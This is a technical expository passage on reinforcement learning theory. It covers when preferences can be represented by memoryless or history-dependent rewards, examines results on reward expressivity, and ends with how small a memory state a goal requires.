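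*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) studies agents that randomize their choices. It uses Pitis's recursion but adds an explicit assumption so that the recursion averages over chance in the environment and not over the agent's own randomizing.

### Can an agent compare everything?

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, either one is preferred or the two are equally good, and some values may not be comparable in this way. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed as possibly incomparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan accept the theorem and conclude that anyone who writes down a reward function has already ruled out incomparable goals, whether or not they meant to. Some versions of utility theory drop completeness, but they don't produce a single reward.

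Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate completeness. They say that evolution fills niches with organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers, and that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and reproduce, which is a threshold to pass rather than a quantity to maximize. These seem to me to be two separate arguments, and neither quite works. Even if no scale ranks grass against grasshoppers, a grasshopper might still be able to rank its own possible futures, which is what the axiom concerns. A threshold also gives a complete, if crude, ranking. Every history in which the organism passes is better than every history in which it fails, and histories with the same outcome tie, so a utility of 1 for passing and 0 for failing represents the ranking.

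### Constraints and gambles

Independence fails for goals with a constraint on an expected value, such as "deliver as much as possible while keeping expected risk below a limit". Bowling and colleagues give an example in which each history has two totals, one to maximize and one whose expected value must not fall below 0.

| History | Total to maximize | Constrained total |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
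| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. A meets the constraint exactly and B breaks it, so the agent prefers A. If each is mixed half and half with RR, both mixtures meet the constraint. The mixture containing B has an expected total of 0.5 and the one containing A has only 0.25, so the preference reverses and the agent prefers the mixture containing B.

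One could reject independence, since limits on risk look sensible. Bowling and colleagues respond with a weaker principle that they think is much harder to give up, *sequential consistency*: what an agent should do after some history must not depend on alternatives that never came about. Suppose an agent gets RR if a fair coin lands heads and chooses between A and B if it lands tails. Before the toss, it plans to choose B on tails, because the chance of RR keeps the plan as a whole within the constraint. Once the coin has landed tails, B on its own breaks the constraint, so the agent switches to A. A defender of risk limits could tell the agent to stick to its plan and count the risk it has already run, but its choice would then depend on RR, which never came about.

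Hamidi and Deacon's second argument is that animals have goals of this kind. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an animal treats them as constraints to satisfy. The best policy under a constraint may be to forage with probability one half, whereas maximizing an expected reward never requires randomizing. The mathematics is right, but a lethal limit applies to what actually happens to the animal, not to an average over what might have happened. Assigning a large loss of utility to death represents such a limit without violating independence. To make their case, Hamidi and Deacon would need evidence that animals keep their expected risk within a budget.

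### Optimal policies without a reward

Continuity rules out absolute priorities. If a designer puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties, no gain in speed makes up for even a tiny loss of safety, so the break-even probability that continuity requires doesn't exist. Such a goal can still be memoryless. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity, keeps the other axioms and temporal gamma-indifference, and obtains the same recursion with a list of numbers in place of r(t). The agent compares the first entries of two totals and looks at the next entries only if the first are equal.

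Carr, Panangaden and Precup show in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that optimal policies can exist without any reward function. They weaken independence to *consistency*, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same C leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but may not reverse it. With a finite horizon, a complete, transitive and consistent ranking always has a deterministic optimal policy.

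One finds an optimal policy by working backwards, choosing the best action at every possible last decision, then at every decision before that, and so on. Consistency guarantees that improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse. However, the resulting policy may depend on the entire history, so its existence doesn't make the goal memoryless.

A goal can have an optimal policy even if no expected reward can represent it. One example is a goal with an unacceptable risk. Any plan with some chance of disaster ranks below every safe plan, and unsafe plans are compared only by their chance of disaster. One safe plan may be better than another, but the two tie if each is mixed with the same chance of disaster. This ranking violates independence and continuity, which any ranking by expected reward must satisfy.

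Completeness and transitivity alone do not guarantee a policy that is best at every stage. Carr and colleagues describe an agent that wants to choose a particular action as often as possible if a coin toss is sure to have gone one way, and as rarely as possible otherwise. Before the toss the outcome is not sure, so the best plan is never to choose the action. If the coin then lands that way, the same plan becomes the worst one, so no policy is best both before and after the toss.

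### Comparing policies that never end

The theorem applies to preferences over finite histories, but many policies run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if, at every step from some step N onward, the agent finds the first policy's distribution over histories so far at least as good as the second's. This rule covers both discounted rewards and long-run averages, because the expected total reward of a policy with a higher average eventually becomes higher and remains so.

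Under this rule, a policy that is far behind for a million steps and then slightly ahead forever is the better one. The rule also leaves some policies unranked. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on without discounting, so its running total alternates between 1 and 0. Another earns 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so its total stays at 0.5. Neither is ever permanently ahead, so the agent can't rank the two policies even though it can rank all finite histories. Abel and Ho, one of whom helped to prove the theorem, describe the rule as "just one choice". Pitis's alternative, horizon continuity, excludes such cases by making the distant future matter less and less. But it also excludes long-run averages, which no finite number of steps can affect.

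### What counts as an event

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. In a Markov world, the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. This is the weakest step in the case for memoryless rewards, because modellers usually choose states for prediction, and such a state, like the coffee robot's location, can leave out what the goal depends on.

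A better defence is that one can redefine the events. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the goals of a designer who may observe more than the agent does, including the state of a small machine that keeps track of the past. If every event includes both yesterday's meal and today's, a reward of 1 for each change of meal represents the diner's goal and satisfies temporal gamma-indifference.

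This defence works for any goal that satisfies the first four axioms, because an event could record the entire history, and the reward would then just be r(t; h) relabelled. Whether a goal satisfies the axiom therefore depends on how events are described. The diner's goal violates it when each event is a single meal but satisfies it when each event is a pair of meals.

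## Goals that no memoryless reward can express

Some goals may be impossible to express with any memoryless reward if the designer cannot change how a problem describes its states and actions. Abel and colleagues studied this by imagining Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learner who maximizes whatever reward she gives him. Alice chooses the reward, which must be memoryless, but she cannot change the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor or starting state.

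### Three kinds of task

Whether Alice can succeed depends on what a task is, and Abel and colleagues considered three answers.

A *set of acceptable policies* divides the deterministic Markov policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the set if all good policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every bad policy has a lower one. A looser criterion allows the good policies' returns to differ, as long as each is higher than every bad policy's return.

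An *ordering of policies* can make finer distinctions and may leave some pairs unranked. In a grid with a goal and a fire, Bob cannot learn from the best policy alone that walking into the fire is worse than standing still. An *ordering of trajectories* ranks runs of a fixed length. It could rank runs that reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or a halfway point within 20, above all others.

Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind of task, there is some environment with a task of that kind that no memoryless reward can express. The result does not extend to every finite environment, although Abel and Ho later stated informally that every such environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. In an environment with one state, a deterministic Markov policy repeats one action, so a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any set. The diner who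 likes variety can be modeled in such an environment. No memoryless reward can express the diner's goal there as an ordering of trajectories, although every set of memoryless policies is expressible.

### A different dish in each place

The main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Abel and colleagues compare this requirement to the logical operation exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

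To make this concrete, suppose a diner has lunch at home and at the office on alternate days, and wants a different dish in each place. Write PS for the policy of eating pizza at home and soup at the office. PS and SP are acceptable, while PP and SS are not. Let p and s be the rewards for pizza and soup at home, and p′ and s′ the rewards at the office. If the diner starts at home, the four returns are:

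- V(PS) = (p + γs′) / (1 − γ²)
- V(SP) = (s + γp′) / (1 − γ²)
- V(PP) = (p + γp′) / (1 − γ²)
- V(SS) = (s + γs′) / (1 − γ²)

So V(PS) + V(SP) = V(PP) + V(SS), which means the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones. A memoryless reward therefore cannot meet the looser criterion either.

Some goals can be expressed under the looser criterion but not the strict one. If the diner objects only to soup in both places, a reward for every pizza satisfies the looser criterion. No memoryless reward satisfies the strict one, because any reward that makes PS, SP and PP equally good gives SS the same return.

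A memoryless reward cannot express the exclusive-or task even if we change the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Under a memoryless reward, an action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whichever optimal action the agent takes in the other. If PS and SP are both optimal, then both dishes are optimal in both places, so PP and SS are optimal too.

For a similar reason, no memoryless reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid whose states are coordinates. Suppose the agent may start in any cell, and a reward makes each of the four policies "always go north", "always go south", "always go east" and "always go west" optimal. Then every direction is optimal in every cell. On a three-by-three grid, all 262,144 deterministic policies are therefore optimal, including those that zigzag.

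Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a general rule for environments where the agent can reach every state. A set of policies is exactly the set of optimal policies for some memoryless reward if and only if it consists of all the policies that take only permitted actions, for some list of permitted actions in each state. This includes policies that randomize, so no memoryless reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would also be optimal.

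Abel and colleagues' other counterexample is less interesting. An agent starts in the left of two states and never reaches the right one. Alice accepts only the policy that takes the second action in the left state and the first action in the right state. A policy that takes the second action in both states behaves identically, so it has the same return under any reward function.

### Finding a reward or ruling one out

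Alice can use *linear programming*, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, instead of finding such arguments by hand. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards weighted by its discounted counts ν(s, a), so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can solve all these inequalities together.

For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

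1. Find the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Calculate the counts ν for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards, within some fixed range, that make ε as large as possible.

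If the largest ε is positive, these rewards express the task, and if it is zero, no memoryless reward does. For the diner, PP and SS form the fringe. Adding their two constraints gives V(PP) + V(SS) + 2ε ≤ V(PS) + V(SP). Since V(PP) + V(SS) equals V(PS) + V(SP), ε cannot be positive.

The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. Starting from an acceptable policy, such improvements never lead into the fringe, where returns are lower, so some optimal policy must be acceptable. Improvements from an unacceptable policy therefore eventually reach the acceptable set, and they must pass through the fringe to get there, so the original policy is no better than a fringe policy. Checking only the fringe saves a lot of work, since with four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic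 policies, but each has only eight neighbours.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has versions for both kinds of ordering, but it only works if rewards can be any numbers. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether some reward satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems where none is known.

Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and the number and similarity of the acceptable policies. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less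 alike. They took this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived cases.

The result is weak evidence about the goals people have, because it depends heavily on how one draws the sets. By default, each set contained two policies. A pair is expressible only if its members differ in exactly one state, since otherwise some mixture of the two does at least as well as one of them. Each policy therefore has only eight possible partners out of 80, so at most a tenth of random pairs can be expressible, but a random pair seldom corresponds to anything a designer would want.

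A second experiment tested the rewards that the algorithm produces. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, the agent slipped sideways 35 percent of the time. Alice accepted two policies, both extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves that could not lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, quickly learned one of these policies from the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The comparison favoured the constructed reward, however, because Alice had to know the acceptable policies before she could compute it.

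### Several aims, caution and lost options

Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all Markov policies, including randomized ones, rather than as a set of acceptable policies. They examine three families of such rankings and find that memoryless rewards cannot express most of them.

An agent may have several memoryless rewards R₁, …, Rₖ and rank policies only by the expected return from each. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single memoryless reward gives the same ranking, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too. Apart from degenerate cases, a single memoryless reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, minimum levels that one return must reach, or rankings by the worst of several returns. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group.

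A mother with one treat and two children illustrates the last of these. Suppose she ranks policies by the smaller of the children's expected shares. Giving the treat to either child scores 0, and tossing a coin scores ½. But the return of the coin toss is the average of the returns of the two actions, so no choice of rewards can make it higher than both.

Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent such caution by applying a concave function, such as a square root, to the total return. A designer might try to do the same with a new memoryless reward whose return is the square root of the old one.

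Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible if γ is at least ½. If two memoryless rewards rank all conceivable infinite trajectories the same way, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

When γ is at least ½, the designer can choose only the zero and unit of a memoryless reward, because ties between trajectories fix the rest. Suppose the best kind of step earns 1, the worst earns 0, and another earns 0.625. With γ = ½, repeating the middle step forever returns 1.25. Taking the best step, the worst, the best again, and then the worst forever also returns 1.25, because 1 + 0 + ¼ = 1.25. Any other memoryless reward that preserves this tie must also place the middle step 62.5 percent of the way from worst to best. At any γ of at least ½, a tie like this exists for every kind of step.

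Skalse and Abate did not settle whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, but it does need some lower limit. At γ = 0.1, the first step on which two trajectories differ outweighs all later steps, so step rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 rank all trajectories the same way as 0, 0.5 and 1. The limit matters little in practice, since designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

The third family concerns what an agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. One of their examples is the instruction to always remain able to return to the starting state. If the environment is a building that the designer knows, a memoryless reward can express this instruction by penalizing every room from which the agent can't return to the start. But no single memoryless reward expresses it in all buildings, because the rooms to avoid depend on which doors lock.

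Skalse and Abate count this as a failure, since reinforcement learning is largely meant to handle environments that the designer does not know, but it is good enough for someone willing to write a new reward for each building. The problem also arises outside modal tasks. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects. A reward on states can express a certain set of acceptable policies in either environment alone, but no single reward on states can express it in both.

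### What should count as a task?

These results seem less damaging to memoryless rewards if a task is simply a behavior to carry out. A designer can make any single deterministic Markov policy optimal by assigning a reward of 0 to the action it prescribes in each state and −1 to every other action. The diner who wants different dishes at home and at the office could therefore adopt PS, and a memoryless reward would make it optimal. The exclusive-or task cannot be expressed this way only because it also requires SP to be equally good.

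Skalse and Abate agree that under this definition the problem is rather trivial. They prefer full rankings because learners in complex environments rarely find an optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. That is a good reason to consider more than the optimum, but not to require a ranking of every pair of policies, since few designers have an opinion about most pairs. Abel and colleagues' partial orderings seem closer to what a designer needs. The exclusive-or task shows that even an ordering of four policies can be inexpressible.

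The reassuring result also covers only Markov policies, and alternating between pizza and soup is not a Markov policy in the diner's original single-state model. A memoryless reward can make alternation optimal only if it gives both dishes the same reward, and then eating pizza forever is optimal too.

### Which failures memory can repair

A history-dependent reward can express a ranking of policies if the ranking satisfies the four axioms about gambles and depends only on the probability of each history under each policy.

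| Goal | Does a history-dependent reward express it? |
|---|---|
| Different actions in two states | Yes, if the agent visits both |
| Always the same direction | Yes, as far as actual moves go |
| A concave function of the return | Yes, with a record of the running total |
| One of two policies that differ only in unreachable states | No, they produce the same histories |
| The smallest of several expected returns | No, it violates independence |
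| Strict priority for one expected return | No, it violates continuity |
| Remaining able to return, in any environment | No, the history may not show what was possible |

A reward can express the exclusive-or task with memory of only the previous action. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward of 1 whenever an action differs from the one before it. At γ = 0.9, PS and SP each have a return of 9, while PP and SS have a return of 0.

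Rewarding each move that repeats the previous direction does the same for the grid. But part of the original failure in the grid has nothing to do with memory. If the agent always starts in the middle cell and never slips, a memoryless reward function can already reward moving west in the cells due west of the start, north in the cells due north, and so on. Only agents that keep to one direction then collect the full reward. The only part of the goal it cannot express is a preference about cells that the agent never visits.

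No reward can express a preference about what the agent would do in a cell it cannot reach, because the agent never acts there and so never earns a reward there. Bowling and colleagues treat policies that produce the same distribution of outcomes as equally good, which seems right for a designer who cares only about what happens. But a designer who expects the environment to change might still care what the agent would do in a cell that is currently out of reach.

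A mother has one treat to give to one of her two children. She is indifferent between the children but prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either one for certain. This violates the independence axiom, which requires her to be indifferent to the coin toss as well. Letting the reward depend on history does not help, because she makes a single decision and has no earlier history.

A similar-sounding goal does need memory. Suppose she has two treats and wants to maximize the expected value of the smaller of the two children's totals. Giving one treat to each child makes the smaller total 1. Giving both to the winner of a coin toss makes it 0, although each child's expected total is 1 either way. She should therefore give the second treat to whichever child didn't get the first, and a history-dependent reward can express this.

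Skalse and Abate explain their theorem with an agent that checks how much of each reward it has already received, but that explanation fits this second goal better. An agent that ranks policies by their smallest expected return never needs memory, because for any policy with memory, some Markov policy has the same discounted state-action counts.

Memory does not make modal tasks expressible in every environment either. If a robot goes through a door and stays in the next room, its history may be the same whether or not the door has locked behind it. Skalse and Abate sketch a different remedy, in which the agent also learns to estimate how well it could perform a second task, such as getting back to the start, and its reward depends on that estimate.

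### Memory among the alternatives

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying a goal. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of Markov policies that the other can. Memoryless rewards are near the bottom. Reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards based on their own state and the current event, can express everything memoryless rewards can, and more. Utility functions on whole trajectories are more expressive still, and functions of trajectory probabilities are even more so. An explicit ranking of all policies is at the top, but this only restates the goal. Subramani and colleagues doubt that any of the most expressive options are practical to optimize in general.

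Changing how policies are ranked can also repair the exclusive-or task, without adding memory. Suppose the diner is equally likely to start at home or at the office, and a memoryless reward gives +1 for pizza at home and soup at the office, and −1 for the opposite choices. At γ = 0.9, the expected returns of PS, SP, PP and SS are 10, −10, 0 and 0. Ranking policies by the absolute value of the expected return puts PS and SP equal first.

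One can also use several memoryless rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a reward with several components can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. A policy is acceptable if its return on each component reaches a minimum level. For this diner, it is enough to require that pizza and soup each make up at least half of the expected discounted total of meals.

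These repairs rank the four deterministic policies the same way but differ on randomized ones. A diner who tosses a coin before every meal scores 0 by the absolute value, no better than PP, but meets both minimum levels, as PS does. The reward for changing dishes gives this diner 4.5, halfway between PP and PS, which matches how often the diner changes dishes. A designer who chooses a formalism that ranks a few familiar policies correctly can therefore end up with odd judgments about others.

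Some equivalences in the comparison depend on unrealistic precision. For instance, Subramani and colleagues show that an arbitrary function of a single memoryless return can express as much as an arbitrary function of the whole trajectory. With γ = 0.1 and rewards of 1 for pizza and 0 for soup, the menu PSPS has a return of 1.010, in which each digit records one meal. Subramani and colleagues recognize that a long enough menu would exceed the precision of any computer.

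The comparison also understates the value of memory, because it ranks only Markov policies. The diner who tosses one coin and then alternates has the same discounted counts as the diner who tosses a coin every day, so no goal that depends only on these counts can separate them, whereas a reward machine can. Two Markov policies with the same counts always produce the same distribution of trajectories, so such cases never arise in the main comparison, which ranks goals defined on counts as more expressive than reward machines. Subramani and colleagues note that this ranking changes once policies may use the history, although the change does not affect any proof that one formalism cannot express what another can.

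Abel and Ho's table of goal languages also records whether each language supports dynamic programming. It lists temporal logic, a category for which they cite work on reward machines, as more expressive than memoryless rewards and suitable for dynamic programming. Strict priorities are also more expressive, but do not support dynamic programming. The table is too coarse in listing long-run average reward as more expressive than memoryless discounted reward, because Subramani and colleagues prove that each can express rankings the other cannot. For example, two routes that lead to the same endless loop have the same long-run average reward, but a discounted reward can favour one of them.

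Even a reward machine cannot express every goal about the past. Suppose an agent must never leave a room. All policies with some chance of leaving at each step are equally bad, because the agent will eventually leave. A temporal logic formula can score staying forever as 1 and these policies as 0. A discounted reward with finite memory cannot, because if the chance of leaving is tiny, the agent usually leaves so late that the discounted loss is tiny too. A reward that depends on the step count can, if it gives 1 at the start and subtracts 1/γᵗ when the agent leaves at step t. At γ = 0.9, the penalty for leaving at step 100 is more than 37,000.

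## How much of the past must be remembered

The penalty for leaving the room depends on the step number, so it becomes a memoryless reward if the state includes a clock. Adding the clock is an example of *state augmentation*, in which a modeller extends the original state with a *memory state*, a summary of the past that the agent updates at each step. The diner who likes variety needs a memory state that holds yesterday's meal, and the coffee robot needs one that holds unanswered requests.

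### Is every goal Markov?

A memory state can record the complete history, and any history-dependent reward then depends only on the present state, which includes that memory. One could therefore object that the difference between Markov and history-dependent goals is just notation.

Hutter (2009) acknowledges in *Feature Reinforcement Learning* that the complete history is always a sufficient summary, but calls it "not very useful". After 30 days, the diner could have any of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) histories, but needs to remember only one meal.

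Besides being numerous, histories never recur, because tomorrow's is always longer than today's. Hutter (2014) points out in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that an agent therefore can't learn by counting what usually happens in each state. The Bellman equation also no longer gives a closed system of equations. The can-collecting robot has two equations in two unknowns because it keeps returning to the same two states. If states are histories, the value of each depends on the values of longer ones, which depend on longer ones still. With a fixed final date, one can work backwards from it, but only by going through all billion histories.

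The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the distinction useless. *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013) notes that many representations can make the same environment Markov. Goals still differ in how small a sufficient memory can be.

### Merging histories

Two histories can share a memory state if every possible future would lead to the same result after either one. In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode used this idea to find the smallest deterministic automaton that can apply a given rule for accepting or rejecting strings of symbols. Strings x and y are equivalent if, for every ending z, the rule accepts both xz and yz or neither. The smallest automaton has one state for each class of equivalent strings.

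For example, the rule "never the same meal twice in a row" has four classes: nothing eaten yet, no repeat so far and pizza last, no repeat so far and soup last, and a repeat already made. The rule "equally many pizzas and soups" has infinitely many classes, because each surplus of pizzas needs a different ending to balance it, so no finite automaton can apply the rule to menus of every length.

Control theorists have a similar concept, the *information state*, which is a summary from which one can predict, for each action, the next reward and the next summary. Hutter's 2009 examples include the last two positions of objects in classical physics, and the number of successes and failures in a clinical trial, where the order of the patients doesn't matter. The doctor's belief state is also such a summary.

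David Kreps studied the corresponding problem for preferences in two 1977 papers. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I* lets utility be an arbitrary function of the whole sequence of states and generalizes the optimality equations to this case. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria. II* investigates when memoryless strategies are optimal if the structure of preferences stays the same over time. A related working paper, *Markov Decision Problems II*, uses the term *summarized utility* for problems in which a summary holds enough information about past rewards. If such a problem is well behaved, some optimal strategy uses only the current state and the summary.

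Modellers usually choose such a summary themselves, perhaps a person's wealth or a record of their habits. Haskell derives it from the preferences instead.

### The smallest memory state

Haskell's decision maker chooses how much to consume in each of finitely many periods, while a physical state, such as the condition of the economy, follows a Markov chain. Two complete histories merge if they have the same utility. Two unfinished histories h and h′ of equal length merge if they meet three conditions:

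1. They end in the same physical state.
2. For every plan f, the decision maker is indifferent between h followed by f and h′ followed by f.
3. If the same consumption and the same next physical state follow both, the two longer histories also merge.

Condition 3 refers to the next period, so one applies the definition from the last period backwards. Each class of merged histories is then one value of the augmented state. Write σ(h) for the class that contains h. The update rule is

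Γ(σ(h), c, s′) = σ(h, c, s′)

so to update the state after consumption c and next physical state s′, take any history in the present class, extend it by c and s′, and see which class the result belongs to. Condition 3 guarantees that every history in the class gives the same answer.

Condition 2 alone would not be enough. Suppose guilt about one lapse will reduce a person's well-being by 4 units today, while guilt about another will reduce it by 4 units tomorrow. Without discounting, any given plan from today onward has the same total value after either lapse. By tomorrow, however, the remaining loss is 0 after the first lapse and 4 after the second. A memory that did not distinguish the two lapses today would lack the information needed to calculate tomorrow's values.

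No summary that works can be coarser than the one Haskell constructs. Suppose one can compute the physical state, the utility of every plan and the next summary from some other summary, and that it assigns the same value to two histories. If the histories are complete, they must have the same utility, so Haskell's construction merges them. If they are unfinished, they have the same physical state and give every plan the same utility, so the first two conditions hold. Any common next step also leads to the same value of the other summary. If histories with the same value merge in the next period, the extended histories therefore merge, which is condition 3. Working back from the end, Haskell's construction groups all the histories that the other summary groups. A diary of the last two meals also works for the diner, but one can recover the smaller memory from it by crossing out the older meal.

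### Yesterday's meal and the lifetime count

How small the memory can be depends on which utilities it has to reproduce. The same construction applies to meals, even though they are not the quantities on a scale that Haskell's axioms require.

Suppose first that, on each day, the diner's utility counts only changes of meal from then on. Before the last meal, histories with the same latest meal merge, and histories with different latest meals don't, because soup tomorrow is a change after pizza but not after soup. The memory is therefore one meal, and the update rule replaces it with the newest. With n days left, the best achievable value satisfies

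Vₙ(P) = max{Vₙ₋₁(P), 1 + Vₙ₋₁(S)}

and the same equation with the meals swapped. Since V₀ = 0, both values equal n, and alternating is optimal.

Now suppose that utility counts changes over the whole life.

| History | Last meal | Changes so far | Lifetime total if PS follows | Lifetime total if SS follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPS | S | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| SPS | S | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SSP | P | 1 | 2 | 2 |

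PPS and SPS no longer merge, because if both diners eat the same meals from then on, the second will always have made one more change. The memory must hold the last meal and the number of changes so far. After 30 days there are two possible last meals and 30 possible counts, from 0 to 29, which makes 60 memory states, far fewer than the billion or so possible histories. But the count never affects a choice, because it adds the same number to every option. Both diners, for example, prefer PS to SS by 2 for their next two meals.

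Haskell's second condition requires the count because it compares levels of utility across different pasts. This suits someone who wants to judge which of two months went better. To choose only the next meal, a weaker condition is enough: h and h′ merge if they give the same ranking of all lotteries over futures. Condition 3 then holds automatically if the utility function over complete histories is fixed. Two histories that give the same ranking of all lotteries also give the same ranking of those whose futures begin with a particular step, so their rankings still match after that step.

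Under expected utility, two histories that merge in this weaker sense have utilities related by

U(h, f) = a + bU(h′, f)

for some constant a and some positive b, unless the agent is indifferent among all futures. In the meal example, b is 1 and a is the difference between the counts. For the quiz show's doubling card, b is 2. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom describes the special case in which all histories that end in the same state merge in this sense.

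The amount an agent must remember to choose well can also shrink over time. If Ann promises to help a friend move, she needs to remember the promise until she has kept or broken it. If she broke it, the loss still affects how well her life has gone, but it no longer affects what she should do.

The count would matter again if the diner had certain other goals. For example, if utility were the square root of the number of changes, the count would affect which gambles over future menus the diner accepts.

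### Choosing with the memory state

Haskell's recursion allows more general attitudes to time and risk than expected discounted reward. Let x be the augmented state and J the best achievable value. Before the last period,

Jₜ(x) = max𝒸 Wₜ(x, c, Mₜ(x, Jₜ₊₁))

Here Jₜ₊₁ is a list of values, one for each possible next physical state, with the memory updated accordingly. The function M reduces this list to a single number v, and W combines v with today's consumption. If M is the expected value and W is u(c) + γv, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. M could instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, and W could make today's utility depend on past consumption.

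The recursion needs a last period from which to work backwards, and raising a future value must never lower M or W. The functions must also be continuous, and the set of permitted choices must be closed, bounded and nonempty and must vary continuously with the state. These requirements ensure that a best choice exists.

Haskell's remaining condition, *Markov feasibility*, requires histories with the same augmented state to permit the same choices. If a canteen allows each customer ten pizzas a month, the state must include how many the customer has left as well as yesterday's meal, just as it had to include the bank balance of the person who wanted to fly in July.

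When these conditions hold, the policy the recursion produces is optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. The proof again works backwards. A policy that uses more history can't improve on the best values in the final period, so it can't improve on those in the period before, and so on back to the first.

### Separating beliefs from tastes

The memory can be divided into the part that affects W and the part that affects M. The first part concerns tastes, such as how much a person enjoys consumption today. The second concerns beliefs about what will happen, although Haskell also includes attitudes to risk here. In one example, the taste memory is a habit stock, an average of past consumption that gives more weight to recent periods, and the belief memory is the person's optimism, which rises in normal times and falls after a crash.

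To derive this division from preferences, Haskell merges memories that give the same M in every physical state, and separately merges memories that give the same W. Together, the two results can replace the original memory if two conditions hold.

First, the same range of memories must be possible in every physical state. This fails if a disaster wipes out all earlier moods, because then only one memory is possible during a disaster, but many are possible in normal times. The modeller must also decide which memories in different physical states count as the same.

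Second, any two different memories must differ in their effect on the current W or the current M. A promise due next month can violate this condition, because Ann has to remember it even though it may change neither how she values consumption today nor how she assesses the coming period's risks. A modeller can still classify the promise as part of her tastes, since Haskell's conditions apply only to deriving the division, not to building a model that already has one.

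The theorem also permits a division between beliefs and tastes that explains very little. The person whose anxiety is both a probability of disaster and a source of unhappiness can satisfy both conditions, but the construction then records the same number twice, once as a belief and once as a taste, so the two never vary separately.

Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of memory has changed. Haskell connects this to an older problem that Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind studied in 1983. Suppose someone buys flood insurance as though a dollar during a flood had one third of the weight of a dollar otherwise. They might think that a flood has a probability of 25 percent and value money equally in both cases, since 0.25 is one third of 0.75. Or they might think that the probability is 10 percent and value money three times as much during a flood, since 0.1 × 3 is one third of 0.9.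 They would make the same choices about insurance either way. If they buy more of it after a flood, their purchases don't show whether they now think floods are more likely or value money during a flood more. Asking them for a forecast might help, but their answer would be a different kind of evidence from their choices.

Haskell's construction has a further ambiguity. Preferences determine W and M only for future values that some plan could produce. One can extend the functions to other values in different ways, and the division into beliefs and tastes may depend on the extension. The extension does not affect the optimal policies, so finding them does not require separating beliefs from tastes.

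### Goals with no small summary

Even the smallest sufficient memory can be large. The traveller with a rule against repeated holidays must remember which places they have visited, though not the order. With 20 destinations, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sets of visited places. The traveller's memory must distinguish all of them, because any two sets differ in at least one place, and a trip there would break the rule after one history but not the other.

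For some goals, no two histories can be merged at first. If a diner with two options each day wants the second half of a 30-day menu to repeat the first half exactly, each of the 32,768 possible histories of the first 15 days requires a different second half. The memory can shrink only as the diner repeats those choices.

Even a single number can require a large memory. For example, the reference level for memorable dinners moves halfway towards the quality of each new dinner. If each dinner has quality 0 or 8 and the level starts at 0, no two 30-day histories lead to the same level, because its binary digits record every dinner. An exact memory must therefore distinguish all 1.07 billion histories, but rounding the level to the nearest tenth after each dinner leaves only 81 possible values. Each update halves the earlier error and rounding adds at most 0.05, so the rounded level is never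 off by more than 0.1.

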